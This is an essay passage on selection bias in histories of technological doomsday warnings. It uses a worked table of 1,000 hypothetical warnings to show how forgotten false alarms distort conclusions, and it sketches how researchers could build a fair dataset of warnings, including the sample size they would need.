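The choice of cases causes a bigger problem, because people remember warnings that came true or led to dramatic action and forget the rest. Big Think's *“Mirror life” and the recurring nightmare of scientific apocalypse* mentions a little-known warning from the 1890s, when engineers were developing electric arc furnaces. According to a Hungarian science writer, nobody could rule out that the heat would set fire to the atmosphere. The furnaces ran without incident. There may be hundreds of such warnings, and leaving them out can produce false patterns.

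Suppose there have been 1,000 warnings, that 100 were true, and that people acted on 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | 10 | 90 |
| **People did not act** | 90 | 810 |

In the full list, 10 per cent of warnings are true, whether or not officials acted on them. Suppose that historians forget the 810 false warnings that officials ignored. Among the remaining 190, 10 per cent of the warnings that officials acted on were true, compared with 100 per cent of those they ignored. A reader of this history would conclude that officials tended to ignore true warnings and act on false ones, although in this example they chose at random.

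A popular history of technological panics can have the opposite bias. If it includes only fears that now look silly, nearly every warning will seem false. Big Think rightly doesn't conclude this from its list of failed doomsday fears, since false alarms about different technologies are weak evidence about the next one.

A fair dataset would start from old newspapers, journals and government records, and include every warning, however obscure, that met a rule fixed in advance. One group of researchers, using only what people knew at the time, would record each warning's features, including whether the argument had survived criticism and whether the people giving the warning worked on the technology. A separate group would record how people responded and whether the danger proved real, with "undecided" as a possible answer to the second question. Two people should judge each entry independently,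 to show how often they disagree.

The sample would also have to be much larger than four cases. Suppose people act on 60 per cent of warnings that have some feature and 30 per cent of those that don't. Researchers would need about 42 warnings of each sort to have a four in five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need many more to separate features that tend to occur together, such as insider alarm and divided experts.

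Nobody appears to have built such a dataset. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from people looking for false alarms, while AI Impacts looked only for scientists who had considered whether their work might end the world. Researchers could avoid hindsight bias by starting a register of current warnings and their features, but they would have to wait a long time for results. Mirror bacteria, for example, may be 10 to 30 years away, and if everyone decides not to make them, researchers may never learn whether the warning was true.
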